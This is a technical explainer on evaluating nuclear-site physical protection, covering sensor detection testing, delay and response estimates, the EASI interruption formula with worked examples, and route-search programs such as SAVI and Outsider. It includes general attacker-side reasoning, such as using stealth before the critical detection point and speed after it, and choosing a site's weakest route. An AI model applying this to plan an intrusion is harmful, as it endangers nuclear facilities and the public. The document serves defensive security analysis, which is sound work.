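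Analysts initially include acts of sabotage that the assumed attacker couldn't carry out, then remove them. If officials later strengthen the design basis threat, analysts can restore those acts without repeating the whole study.

### Detection

A sensor can notice an intruder without anybody at the alarm station finding out, because the signal still has to get there. The full calculation therefore adds a third factor to sensing and assessment:

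P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(transmission) × P(correct assessment)

In the earlier example, with 90% for sensing and 80% for assessment, losing 2% of the signals would lower detection from 72% to about 71%. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration, describes detection as also depending on how long assessment takes and how often harmless things set off the alarm, though the short formula on the same slide leaves both out.

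Each figure applies only to particular conditions. A sensor that reliably detects somebody walking may miss somebody crawling, and snow or uneven ground can change its performance, so a manufacturer's figure from a flat, dry test field may not fit the site or the expected threat. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, warned that the user is responsible for choosing a detection probability that fits the sensor, the surroundings, the site's operations and the expected threat.

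Sites measure how often they sense an intruder by sending people across the sensors. The NRC's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) asks sites to find the weakest spot in each section of the perimeter and the way of crossing that the sensor is most likely to miss. Testers then cross there 30 times. They test the sections in random order so that one doesn't look worse than another just because it was always tested in the morning. The NRC also suggests testing in bad weather. An earlier NRC review, *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, had found the guide's previous version technically out of date, partly because it didn't cover newer sensors that need different tests.

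Correct assessment is harder to measure, and it depends on how many nuisance alarms (alarms with harmless causes) the operators get. The NRC expects sites with its most strictly protected material to act if a section produces more than one a day. At a site with 60 sections, one a day from each is about 22,000 a year. If an intruder comes once in ten years, operators will see roughly 220,000 nuisance alarms for each real one. They may come to expect a harmless cause, as operators did at Y-12 before the 2012 break-in.

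Making a sensor more sensitive can reduce the probability of detection. Suppose the change raises the probability of sensing an intruder from 90% to 95%, but the extra nuisance alarms cut the probability of correct assessment from 80% to 70%. Leaving transmission aside, the probability of detection falls from 72% to 66.5%.

Routine sensor tests don't reveal this effect. In the weekly checks that the NRC describes, the tester tells the alarm station before crossing. An operator who expects a test will look for a person on the screen, so the test mainly checks the sensor and its connection. To find out what an unprepared operator would do, a site would have to mix unannounced crossings with ordinary alarms, which takes longer and could be dangerous if armed guards respond.

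Some camera systems make assessment easier by saving the pictures from just before and after each alarm, which helps if the intruder has left the camera's view by the time the operator looks. Having a guard watch the spot is less reliable because a person's attention to one area declines after about 20 minutes, according to the NRC.

### How much a run of successes can show

Detecting three test crossings out of three is weak evidence that a sensor is good. A sensor that detects only half of all intruders would do the same one time in eight.

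If the true detection rate is p and the crossings are independent, the chance of n detections in a row is pⁿ. To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% lower confidence bound. A site that used the rule for many sensors would overstate the true rate no more than about 5% of the time.

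| Detections in a row, with no misses | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The NRC's goal for perimeter sensors is 90% detection with 95% confidence. Demonstrating this takes 29 detections in a row, and the NRC asks for 30. If the sensor misses once and nobody finds a fault, testers may make ten more crossings and accept 39 detections out of 40. This is slightly too generous, because 39 out of 40 demonstrates a detection rate of only about 89% with 95% confidence. A site with one miss would need 45 out of 46 to demonstrate 90%.

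That shortfall matters less than whether the tests resemble an attack. Thirty crossings by one guard on a dry afternoon show only how the sensor responds to that guard in those conditions. The NRC also accepts a different schedule, with one difficult crossing of each section every week and at least 50 detections in a year. This covers all the seasons, but the site must wait a year for the result, and the sensor's performance may change in the meantime.

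Thorough testing also takes a lot of work. Crossing each of 60 sections 30 times makes 1,800 crossings, and under the standard schedule the site should repeat them at least twice a year.

### Delay

To measure delay, a team tries to get through a barrier with a stated set of tools while somebody times them. The tools should match those in the design basis threat.

Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, examined data from access delay trials at Sandia. Because budgets and time are limited, testers often repeat a trial six times or fewer, and many only one to three times. The same people may do every repetition and get faster as they learn. A real attacker usually gets one attempt, although a well-prepared group might rehearse on a mock-up. Laboratories have no standard procedure for the trials, and it is hard to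 tell from old reports how skilled the team was, so an analyst may not know what kind of attacker a recorded time represents.

Analysts traditionally estimate the delay on a path by adding up a single time estimate for each task. Rivera and colleagues compared this method with a statistical model, using real test data for a path with seven barriers and 28 tasks.

| Method | Total time for the path |
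|---|---|
| Sum of the average times | 3,227 seconds (54 minutes) |
| Sum of half of each average | 1,614 seconds (27 minutes) |
| Statistical model, middle estimate | 3,453 seconds (58 minutes) |
| Statistical model, 95% range | 2,295 to 14,311 seconds (38 minutes to 4 hours) |

Adding averages gives a sound estimate of the average total, but a site can't plan around the average alone because many attackers would be faster.

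Analysts sometimes halve every task time to represent a highly capable attacker. On a path with 28 tasks, this assumes the attacker is unusually fast at all 28. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of being that fast at any one task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of being that fast at three particular tasks is one in a thousand. The exaggeration grows with the number of tasks, so a long path can look weaker than it is compared with a short one, and a site may spend money on the wrong path. The total time also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work, because cautiously short estimates for six small steps can add up to much less than one such estimate for the whole job.

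Rivera and colleagues' model uses a range of possible times for each task and combines the ranges. The choice of method can change the conclusion about a site. If guards need 30 minutes to arrive and detection happens at the start of the path, they are three minutes late when the task times are halved, but according to the model they would arrive in time in more than 97% of attacks.

The model treats the task times as independent, but a skilled team would probably be fast at most of the tasks, so very short totals may be more common than the model predicts. The four-hour upper limit is mainly a result of having so little data. Two of the 28 tasks account for more than half of the average total time, so repeating the trials for those two might improve the estimate more than a new statistical method would.

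Attackers may also be slower than test teams because they are tired, frightened or working in the dark. Rivera and colleagues consider doubling task times justified under severe stress. They take the factor from research on human error rates in nuclear plant emergencies, which is weak evidence of how long it takes to get through a wall. A site that counted on the extra time could easily overestimate its protection.

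### Response time

Sites measure response time in drills. The clock should stop only when enough guards are in position, which may be well after the first one arrives. Response time also depends on where the attackers are going, so analysts need a separate figure for each target.

Suppose guards take 3:40, 4:10, 4:20, 4:30 and 6:50 to respond in five drills, and an attacker needs five more minutes. The guards would have been too late in one drill out of five, even though their average time was 4:42. The site needs to find out why that drill took so long, since a locked gate or a misheard radio call could delay them again in a real attack.

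Drills can make guards look faster than they would be in an attack, because the guards may know that a drill is coming and they know that nobody will shoot at them. A site that always holds its drills on weekday mornings will learn little about its night shift. If the guards arrive within five minutes in three drills out of three, the same confidence calculation shows only that they do so at least 37% of the time.

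### Expert judgment, test data or cautious values

Analysts often have no test data for the exact barrier, tools and attacker they need to assess. They can instead ask experts, use data from the most similar test, or choose a cautious value for the delay time.

Experts can estimate what would be too expensive or dangerous to test, including the performance of barriers that nobody has built yet. Their estimates are hard to check, though, and experts with the same training may make the same mistakes. The National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners' *Vulnerability Assessments*, a British guide for non-specialists, recommends using the government's test timings where they exist. Analysts should justify any other test data and document any judgments they rely on.

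Even a few trials are valuable because test data can show that an expert is wrong. Rivera and colleagues combine expert judgment with test data using Bayesian statistics, which updates an earlier estimate as new data come in. In one of their examples, earlier evidence suggests that a task takes 30 units of time. A single new test result of 15 lowers the estimate to about 24, while ten tests averaging 15 lower it to about 16. The earlier estimate has the most influence when there are few tests, as is usually the case for barriers.

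Cautious values are simple to use and make analysts less likely to call a weak site adequate. But if analysts choose a low detection rate, a short delay and a slow response together, nobody knows how large the safety margin is. The site may then spend money defending against an attack that has almost no chance of happening.

It is usually better to add the caution at the end, by combining realistic ranges for each input and then planning for an attacker near the fast end of the total. Rivera and colleagues suggest, for example, that the fastest 15% of times could represent an expert attacker. Everyone can then see the margin and debate its size. However, this approach needs believable ranges. If analysts have only one trial and a guess, a deliberately low delay time may still be safer.

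## Scoring one route with the EASI model

The Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI) is a formula that combines the detection, delay and response figures for a single path into a probability of interruption, P(I). It is short enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how a site with good sensors and strong doors can still have a low P(I).

### A method for pocket calculators

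Sandia began building computer models of attacks on nuclear sites in 1974, mostly with NRC funding. *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979) describes two of the first, which simulated an attack many times with random variations and counted the outcomes. These programs ran too slowly for analysts to evaluate every way of attacking a site, and it was hard to test the effect of changing an input. Sandia therefore started looking for formulas that would give an answer directly.

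Harold Bennett of Sandia introduced EASI in 1977, and an analyst could run it on a programmable pocket calculator. The first program was for a Texas Instruments model, and *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67* (1977) added versions for Hewlett-Packard machines. Memory was so limited that Bennett and Sasser had to store three numbers in each register to fit a path of 22 tasks on the HP-67.

The NRC wanted the method because its licensing staff had asked for a way to evaluate protection against theft and sabotage. Saul Levine, who directed the agency's research office, passed the results on to them. In *Research Information Letter No. 23 "EASI" Adversary Sequence Evaluation Model*, Levine (1978) recommended EASI as an "ancillary aid" for writing performance-based rules and evaluating sites. By then analysts had used it at three government nuclear sites (Argonne, Oak Ridge and Savannah River),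 and several engineering firms and power companies had tried it.

EASI remained in use after the calculator versions. Sandia produced *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* for the IBM PC in 1985, and its training exercise *Path Analysis* (2011) used a spreadsheet version. The textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* gives the derivation in an appendix, *EASI Model*, in almost the same words as the 1978 report. Sandia now offers PathTrace, a program that still calculates P(I) and the critical detection point for each path.

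### The formula

In EASI, an alarm counts only when it reaches the guards. Its probability is

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

P(D) is the probability of detection, including assessment. P(C) is the probability of communication, the chance that the message gets through to the guards. P(A) is the product of the two, so if P(D) is 0.97 and P(C) is 0.9, P(A) is 0.873.

The guards then have to arrive before the attacker finishes. Bennett and Sasser write the chance of this as P(R|A), the probability of a timely response given an alarm. Let tₐ be the time the attacker still needs when the sensor goes off, and tᵣ the guards' response time. The guards are in time if

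tₐ − tᵣ > 0

Neither time is known exactly, so the analyst enters an average and a standard deviation (a measure of how far the times usually stray from the average) for the response and for each of the attacker's tasks. EASI treats the time remaining and the response time as independent and normally distributed, which means that each follows the familiar bell curve. The difference between them is then also normal, with

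mean μ = E(tₐ) − E(tᵣ)

variance σ² = Var(tₐ) + Var(tᵣ)

where E stands for the average and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. To get the time remaining at a sensor, the analyst adds up the average times of all the tasks still to come, and the variances add up in the same way.

The guards' chance of arriving in time depends only on μ/σ, their average margin measured in standard deviations. The chance is 50% if the average margin is zero, 84% if they are on average one standard deviation early, and 16% if they are on average one standard deviation late.

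An exact value requires the area under part of a normal curve, for which there is no simple formula. EASI uses an approximation:

P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

This is a logistic curve, and the constant 1.7 keeps it within 0.01 of the normal curve.

With a single sensor, P(I) is simply P(A) × P(R|A). With several, a later sensor matters only if no earlier alarm reached the guards, so its contribution is multiplied by the chance that all the earlier ones failed:

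P(I) = P(A₁)P(R|A₁)
+ (1 − P(A₁)) P(A₂)P(R|A₂)
+ (1 − P(A₁))(1 − P(A₂)) P(A₃)P(R|A₃) + …

If the guards receive the first alarm and still arrive too late, later alarms don't help, because guards responding to a later alarm would arrive even later.

### A saboteur's route

Bennett and Sasser demonstrate the method on a hypothetical building. A saboteur gets through the fence, crosses open ground covered by a camera, and forces two locked doors to reach a vital component. The path has seven tasks, because each sensor has to be at the start of a task. The analysts assume that the camera will detect movement about halfway across the open ground, so they split the crossing in two.

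| Task | Average time (minutes) | Standard deviation | Sensor at the start, with P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get through the fence | 2.0 | 0.5 | None |
| 2. Cross the first half of the open ground | 1.0 | 0.2 | None |
| 3. Cross the second half | 1.0 | 0.2 | Camera, 0.3 |
| 4. Force the outer door | 3.0 | 0.3 | None |
| 5. Go down the corridor | 0.5 | 0.1 | Outer door, 0.97 |
| 6. Force the inner door | 3.0 | 0.3 | None |
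| 7. Reach and disable the component | 0.1 | 0.02 | Inner door, 0.97 |

P(C) is 0.9, and the guards take 4 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 0.16 minutes.

P(I) is only 0.352, so the saboteur would succeed in nearly two attacks out of three. It is this low even though the attack takes 10.6 minutes on average and the guards need only four. Detection is also strong, since two of the sensors detect 97% of intruders and the chance that at least one alarm reaches the guards is almost 99%.

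The outer door's sensor, for example, goes off when the door is already open, leaving the adversary 0.5 + 3.0 + 0.1 = 3.6 minutes of work, so the guards are 0.4 minutes late on average. The variance of the margin is 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.02² + 0.16² = 0.126, so the standard deviation is 0.355 minutes. The guards are about 1.13 standard deviations late, and the formula gives them a 12.8% chance of arriving in time.

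The same calculation for all three sensors gives:

| Sensor | P(A) | Time remaining (minutes) | Chance guards arrive in time | Chance no earlier alarm reached them | Contribution to P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.270 | 7.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.270 |
| Outer door | 0.873 | 3.6 | 0.128 | 0.730 | 0.082 |
| Inner door | 0.873 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.093 | 0.000 |

The camera provides most of the protection even though it is the worst sensor, missing seven intruders out of ten, because its alarms leave the guards plenty of time. The inner door's sensor is excellent but adds almost nothing here, since the saboteur needs only six more seconds when it goes off. The calculator works backward from the target and briefly displays the P(I) that the site would have with only the sensors counted so far. After the inner door, that value is about 10⁻¹⁸.

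Sandia's international training course for security specialists has taught a simpler version of EASI, with a fixed time for each task and for the response. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), which is part of the course material, defines P(I) as the chance of detecting the attacker at or before the critical detection point. This version ignores later sensors and communication failures. It would give the saboteur's path a P(I) of 0.30 if the guards took slightly more than 3.6 minutes, and 0.98 if they took slightly less. In EASI, P(I) changes gradually with response time because the model allows for some attackers being slower than average and some responses being faster. The course makes the jump in the simpler version less of a problem by telling analysts to enter a response time that the guards can reliably meet, which should be longer than their average.

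### Changing one input at a time

Analysts can also use the formula to see which improvements would help most. Bennett and Sasser's 1978 programs stored the inputs, so an analyst could change one and recalculate without re-entering the rest. In their report's example of the saboteur's path, raising the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 increases P(I) to 0.751, while cutting the response time from four minutes to two, with the camera unchanged, increases it to 0.907.

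*Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) plots more changes on the same path. The table combines results from both reports with a few more calculated with the same formula.

| Change to the saboteur's path | P(I) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.352 |
| Fence takes 4 minutes instead of 2 | 0.352 |
| Outer door takes 6 minutes instead of 3 | 0.352 |
| Communication never fails | 0.387 |
| Camera detects 80% instead of 30% | 0.751 |
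| Guards take 3 minutes instead of 4 | about 0.88 |
| Corridor takes 2 to 2.5 minutes instead of 0.5 | about 0.9 |
| Guards take 2 minutes instead of 4 | 0.907 |
| Outer door's sensor goes off when the attack on the door begins | 0.907 |

Cutting the first minute from the response time raises the probability of interruption much more than cutting the second. With a three-minute response, guards alerted by the outer door's sensor usually arrive before the saboteur finishes, so nearly all of that sensor's detection probability counts toward the probability of interruption. Cutting another minute adds little because an alarm at the inner door still comes much too late.

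Improving the camera, by contrast, adds about 0.08 to P(I) for every 10 percentage points of detection, whatever the starting level. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, a 2018 thesis project at NSSPI, a nuclear security institute at Texas A&M University, found the same pattern at another hypothetical site, where P(I) was linear in detection and non-linear in delay. A site can therefore expect better sensors to raise P(I) fairly steadily, while extra delay may barely change it until the total delay passes the response time, and then raise it greatly.

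Making the outer door stronger would waste money here. The extra delay would come before the door's own sensor goes off, so it would help only after a camera alarm, which already leaves enough time to respond. Sasser instead suggests a corridor barrier that deploys when the door's very reliable sensor goes off, so that all of the added delay comes after that alarm.

The last row of the table depends on a modeling convention. EASI puts each sensor at the start of a task, and Bennett and Sasser tell users to move a sensor that operates when a door opens to the start of the *next* task. If the door's sensor responded to the first blows instead, the guards would gain three minutes, which would raise P(I) as much as halving their response time. An analyst who puts the sensor on the wrong line of the table makes an error of the same size and could not detect it from the result.

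Bennett and Sasser's other example is a thief, who takes 15.2 minutes on average over eleven tasks and has to get back out through the fence. With the same four-minute average response, P(I) is 0.910, mainly because the outer door's alarm leaves 9.2 minutes while the thief forces the inner door, which takes five minutes, collects the material and escapes. Cutting the response to two minutes raises P(I) only to 0.981. The outer door's alarm already came early enough, so the faster response mainly helps guards act in time on the inner door's alarm, which leaves 3.5 minutes.

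### Where the assumptions can mislead

Bennett and Sasser justify the normal curve for task times by saying that a sum of many random times tends toward that shape. This works best when no single time dominates the total. On the saboteur's path, one locked door makes up three of the 3.6 minutes that remain after the outer-door alarm, so the distribution of the total has roughly the same shape as the distribution of that door's times. Real barrier times can be lopsided, with a few attempts taking much longer than the rest, and a normal curve cannot represent this because it is symmetrical.

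The example's standard deviations are also small. A response time of 4 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.16 means that the guards arrive within about 20 seconds of their average 95% of the time, which would be impressive in a drill and even more so in an attack. If the standard deviation were a full minute, P(I) would rise from 0.35 to 0.49, because the guards are late on average at the outer door and a wider spread makes them early more often. Understating the spread can therefore lower the score when guards are usually late, though it raises the score when they are usually early.

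Like Rivera and colleagues' delay model, EASI treats task times as independent, so it probably understates how much the total time varies. If all the saboteur's task times rose and fell together, P(I) would be about 0.385. At a site where the guards arrive, on average, well before the saboteur finishes, the same correlation would reduce P(I).

EASI also assumes that sensor failures are independent of one another, and that communication failures are too. P(C) is 0.9 in both of Bennett and Sasser's examples, yet some of their results are above 0.9, which is possible only because the formula gives each alarm a separate chance of reaching the guards. That is reasonable if guards occasionally mishear a radio call. But if the radio is broken in one attack out of ten, no alarm in that attack will reach them, and P(I) can't exceed 0.9. The saboteur's path with a two-minute response would then score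 0.88 instead of 0.907. Shared failures among sensors can lower P(I) far more than this.

EASI fixes the times and probabilities before the attack starts, so the modelled attacker can't react to a siren, whereas a real one might hurry, change route or give up. Analysts usually allow for some of this by assuming that attackers move stealthily until the critical detection point and then as fast as they can, because being seen no longer matters. That strategy isn't always the worst case. At NSSPI's hypothetical site, an attacker who rushed the whole way had the best chance of success, which the thesis attributes to unbalanced protection.

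The analyst also has to choose how the attacker gets past each barrier. In an example in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, P(I) is 0.64 if the attacker forces the outer door and 0.91 if the attacker tries a stolen credential, with the rest of the path unchanged. An analyst who considered only the credential would overstate the building's protection.

The choice of route matters at least as much. Sasser states that EASI doesn't determine which attack to analyze, and Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, had already said that its usefulness depends on the user's ability to identify the important ones. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A P(I) of 0.35 on a realistic path is enough to show that the site has a problem, but the attacker may avoid a path that scores 0.95 and take another. The training course lists as a limitation that the method "does not readily show lack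 of vulnerability". Snell, in *Path ANalysis*, describes how later programs deal with this by scoring every path on a diagram of the site.

Finally, P(N) covers the outcome of the fight, but EASI still assumes that the guards who arrive can at least delay the attacker until reinforcements come. Entering the wrong response time can therefore distort P(I). If the saboteur's building has a patrol two minutes away and a full response team four minutes away, P(I) is 0.907 with the patrol's time and 0.352 with the team's. The higher figure is right only if the patrol alone can delay the attacker in the design basis threat.

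### What two decimal places mean

The TI-59 displayed the saboteur's result as 0.3517906773. The third decimal place depends on the method of calculation, since an exact normal curve would give 0.353. Uncertainty in the inputs matters much more. If the camera's true detection rate is between 20% and 40%, P(I) is between 0.27 and 0.43. If the true average response time is between 3.6 and 4.4 minutes, P(I) is between 0.59 for the fastest response and 0.28 for the slowest. The inputs are too uncertain to justify even two digits, so a fair summary would be that P(I) is about a third and very sensitive to response time.

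The 0.35 is a forecast of how likely guards are to interrupt one assumed attacker on one path, calculated from tests, drills and judgment. It is not the share of past attacks that guards have interrupted. Sites have had too few real attacks to check the forecast against.

The second decimal place is still useful in comparisons, because when an analyst changes only one input, many of the errors affect both results in the same direction. The improvement from 0.35 to 0.75 with a better camera is so large that modest errors elsewhere wouldn't reverse it. The difference between 0.88 for guards who take three minutes and 0.91 for guards who take two is too small to base a decision on. But a regulator that required a P(I) of 0.90 would fail the site with the slower guards and pass the other. The rule needs a threshold, but a score just above it isn't good evidence that a site is safer than one just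 below it.

Several researchers have replaced EASI's single detection and communication figures with ranges. Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA (2014), described a version that runs the calculation 5,000 times with varying inputs and shows how widely P(I) varies. Andiwijayakusuma, Setiadipura and colleagues (2022), in *The development of EASI-based multi-path analysis code for nuclear security system*, combined such ranges with a search across many paths. Ozkutuk (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, tried three types of probability distribution, including the normal.

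Replacing each sensor's single detection probability with a range often leaves the average P(I) unchanged. P(I) increases linearly with each sensor's detection probability, so if the errors in different sensors are unrelated, the high and low values cancel out. But the ranges also give an estimate of how low P(I) could be. For this reason, *MAPPS*, a 2019 program by Setiawan, Chirayath and Kitcher, reports the whole distribution, and they advise looking at its low end as well as the mean. EASI would give the same score to two designs that both average 0.8, even if one is almost certainly between 0.75 and 0.85 and the other has a fair chance of being below 0.5.

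## Finding the weakest route and choosing upgrades

EASI scores only the route the analyst enters. To compare all the routes, analysts draw them on a chart called an adversary sequence diagram, and a program searches the chart for the route with the lowest P(I). That value becomes the site's score. Analysts then change one sensor or barrier at a time and search again to find which upgrades would raise the score.

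### Drawing the diagram

*Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, from the 2007 International Training Course at Sandia, sets out the procedure. The analyst divides the site into nested areas, such as the land outside, the grounds, the building and the room with the target, and draws each area as a horizontal bar, with the outside at the top and the target at the bottom. Between each pair of adjacent bars, the analyst draws a box for every way of getting from one area into the next, including walls and roofs as well as doors and gates. Each box has a detection probability and a delay. A path is any line from top to bottom that passes through one box in each layer.

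The number of paths grows quickly because the choices at each layer multiply. The course's sample site has two ways through its outermost layer, then three, three, two and two, with a single target at the end. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out and could leave by any of the 72, so theft has 72², or 5,184, possible routes.

Analysts can shrink the diagram by merging boxes. Two doors of the sample building connect the same two areas and have the same detection and delay, so one box can stand for both, which leaves 48 ways in. Analysts can also remove a layer that gives almost no protection. The course asks them to document what they merged. They may need that record later because merged doors may no longer be identical after one gets a new lock.

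Some routes skip a layer. In a variation on the sample site, the target's enclosure shares a wall with the main building area, so an attacker could break through it without entering the controlled room in between. The analyst adds a box called a jump, which connects the two areas directly. This raises the number of ways in from 72 to 90.

An adversary sequence diagram uses the same walking time to a door from a gate right beside it as from one on the far side of the site. Analysts base that time on either the average distance or the shortest. The average can make a route through a gate and door that are close together look safer than it is.

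Each target, or group of targets in the same place, needs its own diagram. Analysts also have to repeat the calculation for different operating conditions, since a gate staffed by guards during the day may be locked and unattended at night.

### The critical detection point and the attacker's best plan

To find the critical detection point on a path, the analyst starts at the target and works outward, adding up the delays until they exceed the guards' response time. The last sensor the attacker meets before that point is the critical detection point. Detection there or earlier is timely. If the times are fixed and the sensors are independent, P(I) is the chance that at least one timely sensor works:

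P(I) = 1 − (1 − P(D₁)) × (1 − P(D₂)) × … × (1 − P(Dₖ))

Here sensor k is the one at the critical detection point.

With fixed times, an attacker who knows the site does best by using stealth up to the critical detection point and speed after it, as analysts usually assume. Suppose an attacker can open a door quietly in four minutes with a 30% chance of detection, or force it in one minute with a 90% chance. The attacker should open it quietly if an alarm at the door would still bring the guards in time, because the extra three minutes don't matter while nobody is responding. If the alarm would come too late whichever method is used, the attacker should force the door.

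This simplifies the analyst's work because the program needs only the lowest detection probability and the shortest delay that any method gives at each barrier. An attacker needs only stealth or speed at each barrier, depending on which side of the critical detection point the barrier is on. Using both figures for the same barrier therefore doesn't exaggerate the attacker's abilities, even if no one could be both quiet and quick there.

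### Four routes through an invented site

At a hypothetical site, a saboteur wants to damage equipment in a vault, and the guards take exactly five minutes to respond. Sensors at the start of each barrier trigger an alarm before the saboteur has spent any time getting through it.

| Stage | Way through | Detection probability | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the grounds | Fence | 0.8 | 0.5 |
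| | Gate | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cross the grounds | | None | 0.5 |
| Enter the building | Door | 0.9 | 1 |
| | Wall | 0.5 | 3 |
| Enter the vault | Vault door | 0.95 | 4 |
| Damage the equipment | | None | 0.5 |

When the vault alarm goes off, the saboteur needs another 4.5 minutes to finish and the guards need 5 to arrive, so they are too late. An alarm at the building's door leaves 5.5 minutes, and one at its wall leaves 7.5. The critical detection point on every route is therefore where the saboteur enters the building, whether through the door or the wall. For the route through the gate and wall, P(I) is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.70.

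| Route | Total time (minutes) | Chance that any sensor detects the saboteur | P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, door | 6.5 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Fence, wall | 8.5 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| Gate, door | 7.0 | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| Gate, wall | 9.0 | 0.985 | 0.70 |

The average P(I) is 0.88, but the site scores 0.70, because an informed attacker will take the gate and the wall.

Total delay and overall detection probability would not reveal the weakest route. All four routes take longer than the guards' five-minute response time, and the sensors on each detect at least 98% of saboteurs. The weakest route is also the slowest. The wall delays an attacker three times as long as the door does, but its sensor misses half of all attackers, and only detection matters before the critical detection point.

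The entrance to the building is therefore unbalanced. Comparing only the barriers' strength or only the sensors would not show this. The balance also depends on the guards' response time. If it rises from five minutes to six, an alarm at the building's door comes too late because it leaves only 5.5 minutes, while an alarm at the wall still leaves 7.5. The wall is then the better protected of the two entrances, and the weakest route is through the gate and the door, with a P(I) of 0.40, because only the gate's poor sensor can raise an alarm in time on that route.

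### Choosing an upgrade

The table gives the invented site's score (its lowest P(I)) after several possible upgrades. It includes a response of 5 minutes 15 seconds because a real site can't be sure of its response time to the second.

| Upgrade | Response of 5:00 | Response of 5:15 | Response of 6:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Fence sensor detects 95% instead of 80% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
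| Gate sensor detects 80% instead of 40% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Wall sensor detects 90% instead of 50% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Vault door holds for 4.6 minutes instead of 4 | 0.985 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Better wall sensor and stronger vault door | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A better fence sensor doesn't raise the score, because the weakest route doesn't cross the fence. A better wall sensor raises it to 0.94, the same as for the gate and door. Improving the wall sensor beyond 90% would then add nothing to the score, since the attacker could use the door instead.

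Adding 0.6 minutes (36 seconds) of delay at the vault door looks like the best single upgrade. Detection by the vault's excellent sensor, which every route passes, would then be timely. But the guards would have only six seconds to spare, and if they took 5 minutes 15 seconds to respond, the score would fall back to 0.70. A site that chose this upgrade should therefore add more than this minimum delay. With 1.6 extra minutes, the score would stay at 0.985 even if the guards took six minutes.

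The better gate sensor is the least effective of the useful upgrades if the guards take five minutes to respond, but the best single upgrade if they take six, because earlier detection leaves more room for delays. An analyst who relied only on the five-minute figure would rank the sensor below the stronger vault door, so it is worth comparing the upgrades at several response times before spending money.

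Analysts should also test upgrades separately. In the International Training Course's example of a single path with a P(I) of 0.64, three changes together raise P(I) to 0.997: a faster response (40 seconds instead of 120), 30 more seconds of delay at the target, and a better sensor on the outer door. The course notes that the site probably doesn't need all three. On its own, the faster response raises P(I) to 0.89, the extra delay to 0.89, and the better sensor to 0.91. The extra delay is therefore as effective here as cutting the response time by two-thirds, and would presumably cost much less than the extra guards needed for a faster response.

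### Searching millions of routes

An analyst can check four routes by hand, but a theft analysis of a real site may involve millions. *The SAVI Vulnerability Assessment Model* (Winblad, 1987) describes a Sandia program for personal computers that calculated P(I) for every path on a diagram. SAVI, short for Systematic Analysis of Vulnerability to Intrusion, covered theft and sabotage by outsiders, including outsiders with help from an insider. For theft, the analyst could require the guards to stop the thief before the material left its normal place, or only before it left the site.

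SAVI searched exhaustively. It generated every route, calculated its P(I) and kept a list of the ten worst. This method can't miss a route that is on the diagram, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of routes. Two years later, *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) presented a faster replacement called Outsider, which was part of a larger package, ASSESS (Analytic System and Software for Evaluation of Safeguards and Security).

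For sabotage, Outsider adapts a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. It works backward from the target and records the attacker's best way onward from each area. At the invented site with a five-minute response, it would start at the vault, where 4.5 minutes remain, and compare the two ways into the building. Both alarms are timely, so it would select the wall, which has the lower detection probability, and record a P(I) of 0.5 from there to the target. It would then compare the gate with the fence and select the gate, for a total P(I) of 0.70. It doesn't need to evaluate the gate and door together, because the wall is better for the attacker regardless of how they entered the grounds.

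The backward search saves no work with only four routes. But a diagram with six layers and ten ways through each has a million routes and only sixty boxes, and the search finds the weakest route by examining each box only once.

Theft is harder to analyze because the best exit depends on the whole entry route. A thief who has broken through a door can leave through the same hole, so Outsider counts a barrier forced on entry as giving no protection on exit. It builds entry routes from the outside, always extending the most vulnerable one so far, and works out the best exits only for entry routes that still look promising. It stops when no unfinished route could be more vulnerable than those it has already found.

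Snell and Bingham compared the two programs on the same computer. Their larger diagram had about 6.7 million combinations of route and tactics, counting each route once for every mix of force and deception.

| Task | SAVI | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, small diagram, one response time | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Theft, small diagram, one response time | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Theft, large diagram, one response time | 10.5 hours | 27 seconds |
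| Theft, large diagram, ten response times | 25.5 hours | 246 seconds |

Comparing five upgrades on the large diagram for ten response times would have taken more than five days with SAVI and takes about 20 minutes with Outsider. Snell and Bingham deliberately made this diagram difficult for their method by giving every box the same performance. No route looks more promising than another, so the program has to try a great many. They reported that every realistic theft analysis they had run took less than 30 seconds for ten response times.

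A later training program, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, also searches a whole diagram for the routes with the lowest P(I). It is for students who have learned the simplified, fixed-time version of EASI.

### Maps and simulated attackers

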